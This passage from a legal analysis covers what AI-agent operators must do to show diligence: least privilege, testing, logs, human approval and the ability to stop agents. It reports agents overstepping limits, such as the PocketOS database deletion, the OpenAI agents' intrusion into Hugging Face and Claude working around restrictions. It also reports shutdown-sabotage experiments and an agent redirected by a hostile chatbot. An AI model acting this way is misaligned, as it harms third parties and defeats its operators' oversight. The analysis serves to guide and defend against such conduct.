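Courts have decided too few cases about agents to supply a list of the precautions a judge would look for when an operator has to prove its diligence. Official guidance comes closer to supplying one, and governments issued two detailed documents in May 2026.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Singapore's advice to organisations that use agents. IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies, some of which describe their own controls in it. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Neither document is binding, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that operators remain legally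 accountable for what their agents do. In a negligence case, either side could offer the guidance as evidence of what careful operators do.

### Choosing work that suits an agent

The least burdensome precaution is to give the agent a job in which mistakes do little damage. IMDA suggests asking how much error the work can tolerate, which systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone could undo its actions. By these criteria, an agent that schedules internal meetings poses little risk, but one that emails outsiders poses more because nobody can take back a message that a supplier has read.

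Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says the new system saves it $121,000 a year in licence fees. It sells the product, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but sorting the work does not seem to have made the agent uneconomic.

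The wholesaler might spend a day on the same exercise, but it would lose more time because the agent would no longer do some tasks. The five countries' agencies also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent at all. If the wholesaler orders the same 40 items every week, an ordinary script could place the order and would have no ability to enter a restricted system.

An operator can misclassify an agent's risk by considering only its task. The agent at PocketOS was doing routine work in a test environment, which most people would have classed as low-risk, but it could reach the live database from there. A court could ask for the wholesaler's risk assessment and check whether it covered the agent's access as well as its job. A one-page note written before the incident would be better evidence than a long document written the week after.

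### Limiting what the agent can reach

The main rule, which security specialists call "least privilege", is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The wholesaler could open a separate account for the agent at each supplier, with permission only to place orders. It could add a spending limit and use passwords that expire when the job ends. IMDA adds that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

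Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Separate hardware blocks anything beyond those limits and records the attempt. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so it cannot leak them.

The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent much like the wholesaler's. To avoid friction, a firm gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Broad access therefore makes both attacks and mistakes more harmful.

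For a firm with a handful of supplier accounts, setting limits on an agent's access is mostly a few hours' work. The continuing inconvenience is that the agent will sometimes stop for lack of access, and somebody will have to decide what to do. The limits tend to fail when a busy employee responds by widening the agent's access to finish one order and never narrows it again. A judge could ask for a list of everything the agent could open on the day of the incident, with the date somebody last reviewed it.

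### Why a missing permission is better evidence than an instruction

PocketOS had both kinds of control available and relied on the weaker one. Its agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes one of the agent's written rules, telling it never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Read literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, because Git is a program that tracks changes to code and the agent deleted the database by sending a request to Railway, the cloud host. A person would probably have understood the point of the rule anyway, and PocketOS depended on the agent to do the same.

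Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that customers could create digital keys limited to a single project, or to one environment within it. The key that the agent found gave access to everything in the account. With a key limited to the test environment, the request to delete the live database should have failed whatever the agent decided.

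After an incident, an expert can also confirm that an agent lacked a permission by trying the same action with the same key, but nobody can establish that a model would always have followed an instruction. Withholding access is also somewhat inconvenient for the operator, so it is better evidence than an instruction that the operator took its own rule seriously. IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding system for similar reasons, adding that instructions vary from user to user and that an agent may bypass or "forget" them.

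Instructions still have some value. The wholesaler's agent has to send email, and no permission setting can separate a polite query from a defamatory one. IMDA accepts that a second model that checks the content may work best for such harms, which are hard to define in fixed rules. A written instruction is also evidence of what the operator wanted, which matters if a claim depends on intent.

Permissions can also be a poor guide to what an agent can reach. Nobody seems to have deliberately given the PocketOS agent the key, which was in a file on the user's machine. A court should therefore ask what the agent could actually reach, which may be far more than the operator intended. Running the agent on a machine that holds no other keys would prevent most of this problem at little cost.

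PocketOS could fairly reply that Railway shared the blame. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make clear which key to choose and that the easiest way to create a key gave it too much access. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane spent hours helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

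If one of those firms had sued, a court would probably have found PocketOS at least partly careless. Keeping a powerful key away from the agent would have taken little effort, and a software company can be expected to know how to do it.

### Testing the agent and its limits

An operator can test how the model behaves or whether the limits around it hold. Testing the limits is easier. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions stop them. With the supplier's agreement, the wholesaler could log in with the agent's account and try to open the supplier's restricted area, which takes minutes and gives a clear result.

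Limits on data need more elaborate tests. City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an agent that answers employees' questions from internal records. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it using seven accounts with different access rights, asking increasingly indirect questions about information outside each account's area. For example, an employee cleared only for property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. To find leaks, the testers compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

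Testing how an agent behaves can find problems that checking whether orders arrive would miss. Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer screen much as a person does. One agent, which filled in applications for social assistance, included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Another, which had to talk to chatbots, sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses because a hostile chatbot told it to. The wholesaler's agent might likewise send a supplier too much customer data, or follow instructions that somebody had planted on a supplier's page.

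The cost of testing depends mostly on how realistic the tests are. If each practice order cost 50 cents in model fees, 3,000 of them would cost $1,500, but building a convincing dummy supplier site would probably cost more. A small firm could reasonably test the limits it sets on the agent and rely on the vendor's test results for the model's general behaviour, if the vendor discloses them.

Test results also go out of date. IMDA recommends a fresh review after changes to, for example, the model, the tools or the business. The vendor may update the model without the wholesaler doing anything. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

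Gradual release covers part of this gap. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave agentic coding tools only to its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without certain connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. The wholesaler could start with one supplier for a month and add others if nothing went wrong.

In court, a useful test record would identify the model version and its permissions, and describe the failures and what the operator changed afterwards. If the record showed no failures, a judge could reasonably suspect that the tests were too easy, though the agent might have been excellent.

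### Keeping logs and reading them

Logs let an operator reconstruct what its agent did. Monitoring means a person or a program reads them soon enough to intervene. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends keeping records of the agent's permissions, prompts, system instructions, tool use, approvals and security alerts. The firm expects these records to help show what a company intended, which risks it knew about and which safeguards it had in place.

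Storing this material is usually cheap, but reading it takes time. The agencies warn that an agent's logs can be long, repetitive and poorly structured, so important entries are hard to find. The wholesaler would do better with a few automatic alerts, such as for any refused login or any attempt to visit a website outside an approved list. Limits on access make these alerts more useful, because an agent that tries to exceed them leaves a record of the attempt, whereas an intrusion may look like ordinary work if nothing is restricted.

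Monitoring often detects harm too late to prevent it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, less time than most people need to open an alert. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent, but these measures help mainly with harm that builds up over minutes or hours. Researchers have also found gaps in the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

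Some records are less reliable than others. After the deletion, the agent wrote a confession saying it had "guessed" that its command would affect only the test environment. The model composed this text in answer to Crane's question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The request the agent sent to Railway is much better evidence. The operator should also keep logs where the agent cannot alter them, as the agencies advise.

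When the vendor holds the logs, IMDA advises organisations to ask for logging of tool calls and access history before they buy. If the vendor refuses, IMDA advises them to consider another product or give the agent less to do. An operator would have to explain why it accepted an agent with no usable records and then connected it to a supplier's systems.

### Human approval at an agent's speed

Approval, unlike monitoring, makes the agent wait. If Railway had held the deletion until Crane confirmed it, the agent's speed would have made no difference. Both IMDA and the agencies recommend approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. The agencies add that the designer or operator, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

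People are bad at supervising a system that nearly always works, because they stop paying attention. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, but every participant followed it instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Psychologists call this automation bias. The paper also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle went wrong.

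Requiring fewer approvals helps employees review each request more carefully. If the wholesaler's agent places 200 orders a week and an employee spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take nearly seven hours. The work is dull, so the employee will probably start to skim. If the agent needs approval only for new suppliers and orders above $5,000, there might be ten requests a week. The employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in less than an hour.

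How an agent asks for permission also matters. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission but by default must ask before it changes them, and that permission lasts only for the session. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command would do. Tencent can also require fresh approval if a command resembles one the user has already accepted but looks riskier.

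IMDA suggests two signs that approval has become a formality: reviewers hardly ever reject anything, and they respond very quickly. An employee who has accepted 500 requests in a row, taking about two seconds over each, has probably stopped reading them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The wholesaler could find out by occasionally inserting obviously wrong orders and counting how many the employee catches. That count would be much better evidence of effective review than a policy stating that a human reviews every order.

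The surrounding software also has to enforce the approval requirement. In the incident that IMDA's legal working group discussed, the agent released its bug fix because the engineer whose approval it needed was away. IMDA's framework recommends denying the action by default when nobody can respond. Under that default, Alice would have woken up to find her class full, but missing a class is much less harmful than a break-in.

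Htin worries that human reviewers end up taking the blame for badly designed systems. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin would therefore treat a firm as negligent if it assigned a person to supervise an automated system, especially in high-risk work, without designing the job around the limits of human attention. The firm would also have to train reviewers on how the system fails. On that view, the wholesaler could not prove its diligence by showing that an employee had clicked "approve". The EU's top court reasoned similarly in the *juris* case, when it refused to let a company escape liability by blaming an employee.

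Human approval is a meaningful safeguard when it covers a small number of serious actions and the approver has the time and knowledge to refuse. It is a very weak way to supervise everything an agent does, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### Acting on warnings

An operator should take more precautions after a warning about its own agent than after a report about someone else's, but even a report about someone else's can justify a quick check. Futurism compares PocketOS's loss to one the previous summer, when another startup's owner said a Replit coding agent had deleted a key database. That report gave PocketOS a reason to check what its own agent could delete.

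The law firm Alston & Bird discusses whether prosecutors could prove an operator's knowledge or intent under American computer crime law when an agent hacks somebody on its own initiative. Evidence that could count against the operator includes ignoring earlier warnings, disabling safety controls and knowingly granting excessive permissions. The same facts would be at least as damaging in a negligence claim, where the claimant has less to prove.

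To respond to a warning, the wholesaler usually has to investigate and go without the agent for a few days. The most common failure is probably that an alert reaches somebody who lacks the authority to act on it. A court could ask who received each warning, when they read it and what they changed. If the operator only made an instruction firmer, it has a poor answer, and Brown may have this problem in the *Capconvert* case.

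### How two AI companies fared

OpenAI and Anthropic know more about agents than almost any other operator, and both missed things.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, a summary by the security-report aggregator ThreatCluster, dates the intrusion from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had detected it earlier that week, largely with its own AI. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to evaluate their hacking skills.

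OpenAI's later technical report showed that the damage was wider. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also entered OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks in advance. The company has since withdrawn one of the models involved, a research prototype.

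The incident is better evidence about supervision than about ordinary purchasing agents. OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so it had strong reason to watch closely, yet the victim detected the intrusion itself. The warning signs probably look clearer now than they did then, because any evaluation of hacking skills will produce some alarming behaviour. But the fact that such behaviour was expected was also a reason to build stronger barriers around the test.

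Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 concern less dramatic conduct, some of it during ordinary internal use. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

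Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was the change it announced, although it also had the expertise to write better instructions and may have done so.

The wholesaler could argue that if these companies did not notice a problem in time, nobody should expect a small firm to do so. That is a good argument about monitoring, but a much weaker excuse for leaving a supplier's password where the agent could find it, since removing the password did not require noticing a problem. The police case also suggests that outsiders may not realise that an agent has done something to them, so an operator that discovers such an act should tell them promptly, even if the harm looks small.

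### What the official guidance settles and leaves open

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems and, unlike the other two documents, is binding. It would probably not cover the wholesaler's purchasing agent, but it would normally cover an agent that screened the wholesaler's job applicants.

The duties in Article 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European claimant therefore cannot yet rely on them as duties in force, although a court might still treat them as a sign of what lawmakers consider sensible.

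| Step | Singapore's framework | Australian-led guidance | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Weigh the risks; the organisation decides whether what remains is tolerable | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Access | The minimum, preferably with limits outside the model | The minimum, with short-lived credentials and repeated checks | No specific rule |
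| Testing | Before use, and again as the system or its setting changes | Before and during use, including attempts to get past safeguards | No general duty to test; input data must suit the purpose if the deployer controls it |
| Logs | Most attention to high-risk actions; no fixed period | Comprehensive, and out of the agent's reach | At least six months, for logs the deployer controls |
| Human oversight | Approval at significant points, with audits of the reviewers | Approval before high-impact actions | People with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
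| Warnings | A response that fits the risk | Less access for an agent that behaves unexpectedly | Report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

The two sets of guidance contain mostly the same practical steps. An operator should give the agent little access, put limits outside the model where possible, and require a person's approval before serious actions. An operator that did none of these would find it hard to show that it was diligent in any of the countries involved.

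The agencies and IMDA disagree most about which tasks are suitable for agents. The agencies would confine agents to low-risk work, while IMDA presents Terminal 3's payroll agent, which handles every employee's salary, as an example of good control. If a court adopted the agencies' advice as the legal standard, many firms whose agents can spend money would breach it simply by using them. A court seems unlikely to do this, because the agencies describe their document as general material and not legal advice. But the advice makes it harder for an operator to claim it was not warned.

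Neither document specifies how often an operator should review permissions, how many tests are enough or how quickly somebody must answer an alert. Article 26 sets a figure only for how long logs must be kept, and does not define how much competence a supervisor needs. Some vagueness is unavoidable in rules that cover businesses as different as banks and florists.

A more serious gap is that IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That makes sense when the organisation would bear the loss. But the supplier never agreed to any risk, so the wholesaler's opinion that a small chance of a break-in was acceptable should not be decisive. A judge would have to decide independently whether it was acceptable, perhaps using the Hand formula.

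### Adjusting the standard to stakes, size and skill

An operator should give most weight to the harm the agent could do with its access, even when the task sounds trivial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case, reported by ABC News in August, in which an AI assistant was asked to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The harm was small, but the case is close enough to Alice's fictional one to suggest that users can cause trouble for strangers without doing anything risky.

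Size is a weaker reason for leniency. A firm with ten employees cannot watch its agent all night, and a court should not expect it to. But the supplier's loss is the same whether its customer is large or small. It would be fairer to let a small firm choose cheaper precautions, such as a narrower task and a low spending limit, than to excuse it from controlling the agent. EU law similarly adjusts the penalty for smaller firms but applies most of the duties regardless of size. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms.

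Skill affects what an operator should notice. A software company should recognise a key that opens a whole account, while a florist using the same service might reasonably trust the default setting. The florist would still need to ask for help before connecting an agent to other people's systems, since a lack of expertise did not excuse Brown. Reviewers need relevant skill too. IMDA gives the example of people who use AI to write code but cannot judge whether it is sound. The wholesaler's stock clerk could spot a wrong price or quantity, but should not approve changes to the agent's access.

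For a firm like the wholesaler, with a possible $2 million loss to a supplier, a court could reasonably expect the following:

- separate supplier accounts for the agent, on a machine without other passwords
- a recorded attempt to enter the restricted area with the agent's account, repeated after major changes
- approval for new suppliers and unusually large orders
- an alert for refused logins that somebody reads the same working day

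None of this requires a security department. If the wholesaler had done it all and the agent still got in through an unknown flaw in the supplier's site, the wholesaler would have a good argument that it had been diligent. If it had only the written rule against entering restricted systems, it would probably lose.

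## The capacity to stop an agent and repair what it did

Limits, tests and approvals make harm less likely, but some agents will still do harm, and the operator must then be able to halt them. Those precautions don't ensure that it can, since the wholesaler could choose its agent's permissions carefully and still employ nobody who knows how to shut the agent down on a Sunday night.

An operator that cannot halt its agent cannot obey a court order to stop using it. Courts generally do not excuse an inability that a party caused itself, so the operator would not help its case much by arguing that nobody had ever worked out how to halt the agent.

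An operator that cannot stop its agent also cannot limit a loss that is still growing. Suppose the break-in costs the supplier $250,000 an hour, and the supplier phones the wholesaler after the first hour. The loss is $2 million if the agent runs for eight hours, but $375,000 if the wholesaler halts it 30 minutes after the call. Even if the break-in was nobody's fault, the supplier could argue in negligence that the wholesaler should pay the $1,625,000 difference, because a reasonable firm would have been able to act on the call.

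This argument works only for harm that builds up, unlike the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### Where somebody can halt an agent

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that an operator can stop the program that carries out a model's requests, whatever the model produces next, by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

Telling the model to stop is less reliable, as Brown's commands in *Capconvert* suggest. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, and explicit instructions to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. These artificial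 tests don't show how often agents resist at work. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

Agents can also obey the wrong person. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop mechanism should therefore verify who is giving the command without relying on the agent to do so.

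Perez lists six points at which somebody can halt an agentic system.

| Point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model provider | The program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The operator | The program may try again, pick another tool or find another route |
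| The server that runs the program | The operator or its cloud company | Somebody can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model provider | The program continues, and so do the requests it has already sent to tools |
| The processors underneath | The chip maker or a regulator | Existing systems, because export controls restrict who can acquire chips, not what the chips do afterwards |
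| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Anything the agent has set going elsewhere; a sudden cut may also destroy the logs |

Stopping the agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done, including the messages it sent, the orders and payments it made, and the records it changed.

Perez is writing partly about systems much larger than a purchasing agent, and the wholesaler doesn't need all six points. It can't control the processors or the power station, but it controls the agent's connections to tools and probably the program too, which should be enough if it acts on both. If it only cancels one password, the agent might look for another, and if it only shuts down the program, a copy might still be running on somebody's laptop. The supplier can also disable the agent's account on its own system, and may be able to do so faster.

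In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but passed messages through a shared store of software components, so the list needs one more check. If the wholesaler ran several agents that could write to the same files, it would need to confirm that a second agent had not picked up the first one's task.

### How often anybody has stopped a harmful system

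Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

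In 972 of those incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241, the system was most often stopped by a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product (76 incidents), and least often by a technical cut-off inside the system (32).

Perez judged that a stop was possible but absent in 632 of the 972 incidents. The missing element was legal authority in 83% of cases involving informational harms, such as deepfakes. It was the technical means in 80% of cases involving physical harms and 86% of cases involving agentic systems.

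The last figure is weaker support than it seems for making operators build a way to stop their agents. It rests on 35 cases, and of the 30 that lacked the technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. A car that cannot recognise a lorry in time has a different problem from a purchasing agent that nobody knows how to switch off. The comparison with informational harms also partly reflects the coding rules, which treated platform-distributed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority.

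The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped a system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. The main finding seems fairly robust, since the no-stop rate was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. Even so, two models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five.

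The feasibility findings are much less reliable. The models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available but unused, or could have been built but wasn't. A court would care about that difference, because ignoring a working stop is a different mistake from never building one. Perez reports no agreement figure for the distinction between missing technology and missing authority.

The database also contains only reported harms. If an operator halts its agent before anyone is harmed, the incident will probably never appear, so the study cannot show what share of all AI failures go unstopped. The study still suggests that operators should not count on someone else to step in.

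### The cost of a coarse stop

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

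The government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, noting that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, but it obeyed the government and suspended the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the suspension frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology.

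Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on June 26, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic's stop worked, but it was too coarse to target only the foreign nationals the order concerned. The company could obey only by cutting off Americans as well, for more than two weeks. It could not have used inability as a defence, because it was able to comply, even though doing so was very burdensome. An operator with only coarse control over its system has to shut off more of it to obey a narrow order.

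The wholesaler could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent reaches 40 suppliers through one shared login, an order to keep the agent out of one supplier's system could force the wholesaler to suspend automated purchases from all 40. With a separate account for each supplier, it could cancel one and keep using the rest. Separate accounts also limit the damage an agent can do.

An operator with only coarse control is not always careless. Anthropic had little reason to expect an order that sorted users by nationality, and checking nationality in advance would have meant demanding identity documents from an enormous number of people. That excuse will be weaker next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users'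 nationality. An order about a single supplier is much easier to foresee, particularly once that supplier has complained.

### What existing and proposed laws require

The EU AI Act divides the task of stopping a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Neither provision is binding yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

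Under Article 26(5), the deployer must act when it has reason to suspect a risk and cannot wait for proof of harm. The same trigger would be sensible for agents outside the high-risk category, such as the wholesaler's.

Perez mainly criticizes the Act for leaving the difficult decisions open. It does not define a safe state or settle who may restart a system and on what evidence. The deployer decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, often relying on information from the provider, which has an interest in keeping the system running. The duty to act can also fall on the wrong firm. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, although the original provider may still run the model and be better able to stop it.

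Few other laws go even this far. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. South Korea's requirement could apply to an ordinary operator. The head of a central government agency can ask anyone who develops or uses the technology to shut it down to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause. A supplier's financial loss would not count as harm to life or health.

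The United States has no comparable law for AI systems already in operation. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this, for example by audit or inspection. Breaking these rules could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to follow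 the order in the meantime.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill was unveiled in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. A supporter quoted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that no current law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez wrote in October. He objects that the bill would allow a shutdown order only after an incident, and would set no expiry date or conditions for switching the system back on.

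The bill would require a company to maintain the ability to stop, however difficult that was. The Secretary would take good-faith efforts into account when setting a penalty, and a trivial violation or technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

The wholesaler would be far too small for the bill to cover. The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only if training the model took more than $100 million worth of computing power. However, an order to the wholesaler's model provider might still leave the wholesaler without a working agent at short notice.

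### Stopping the purchasing agent

Suppose the supplier phones to say that the agent is inside its restricted system. Somebody at the wholesaler has to be willing and allowed to act on the call. Having a stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area railway station in February 2026, in which a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it costs a small firm almost nothing to tell everyone who answers the phone how to stop the agent, or whom to wake.

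The wholesaler should first cut off the agent's access, because that prevents further harm without destroying evidence. To do this, it would cancel the agent's passwords and digital keys and ask the supplier to disable the account. It should also end any existing sessions, because on some services they stay open after a password change.

The wholesaler then has to deal with work already under way. It should copy the logs, switch off scheduled jobs, end any programs still running and remove unsent orders and emails from the queue. If the model provider or a cloud company holds some of the logs, the wholesaler should ask that company the same day not to delete them.

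A competent person should then confirm that everything has stopped, a step Brown apparently left out. The agent's statement that it has finished is poor evidence. The supplier's access records and the model provider's usage figures are better, since an agent that is still working will normally keep sending requests to its model. If the wholesaler has no one who can read these records, it should pay someone who can. A day without activity would be reassuring unless the agent has a job scheduled to start on Monday.

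All of this is difficult to improvise, so the wholesaler could practise twice a year by giving the agent a dummy order, triggering the stop and timing how long the agent's last action takes to end. It should repeat the test after adding a tool or changing vendors. In court, a dated record of the firm stopping its agent in 11 minutes would be much stronger evidence that it could stop the agent than a vendor's brochure describing an off switch.

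An operator can also make an agent's access lapse by default. Some researchers have proposed processors that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. The wholesaler could similarly use passwords that expire every evening unless an employee renews them. An agent forgotten over a long weekend would then lose its access even if nobody noticed the problem. But the employee might start renewing the passwords out of habit, just as reviewers can start approving every request.

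### When stopping does damage

An abrupt stop can cause harm. In a chemical plant, cutting the power may let heat and pressure escape and cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. Under American workplace safety law, a court that halts an imminently dangerous operation must still allow the employer to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner" where necessary.

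The wholesaler's agent might have paid for an order without recording it, so whoever takes over could pay again. If the wholesaler supplies hospital kitchens, a missed delivery could matter more than a duplicate payment. The wholesaler could reasonably block new orders at once and have an employee finish the ones in progress by hand. It would still need to cut off the agent's access to the injured supplier immediately, because ending a break-in is urgent and interrupts no legitimate work.

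Operators can make stopping an agent less disruptive by preparing a substitute. The wholesaler might keep a printed list of suppliers, contacts and usual quantities that staff could work from for a week. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption. A small wholesaler probably needs no such law, but a firm without a fallback is strongly tempted to leave a misbehaving agent running.

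A fallback would also help the wholesaler in a contempt case. If a court ordered the wholesaler to stop the agent immediately, and it took two days to comply because none of its staff knew how to order stock, a judge could fairly ask why it had become so dependent on the agent. If a safe stop would take two days, the wholesaler should tell the court before the deadline and ask for more time.

### Notice and repair

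Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, so the operator must make some preparations for repair in advance. Perez recommends a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles or, as Railway now does, keeping deleted data recoverable for a time. The wholesaler could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes and release its orders once a day. It should also keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. Delays slow the work, so they suit actions that are hard to reverse and rarely urgent.

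The people affected need to know what happened. The supplier can protect itself much better if it learns promptly which parts of its system the agent entered, when, what it copied and whether it has stopped. Customers may need a warning if the agent exposed their details. Under the GDPR, a firm responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The wholesaler won't know everything on the first day, but a short notice that is marked as incomplete is more useful then than a full one a month later.

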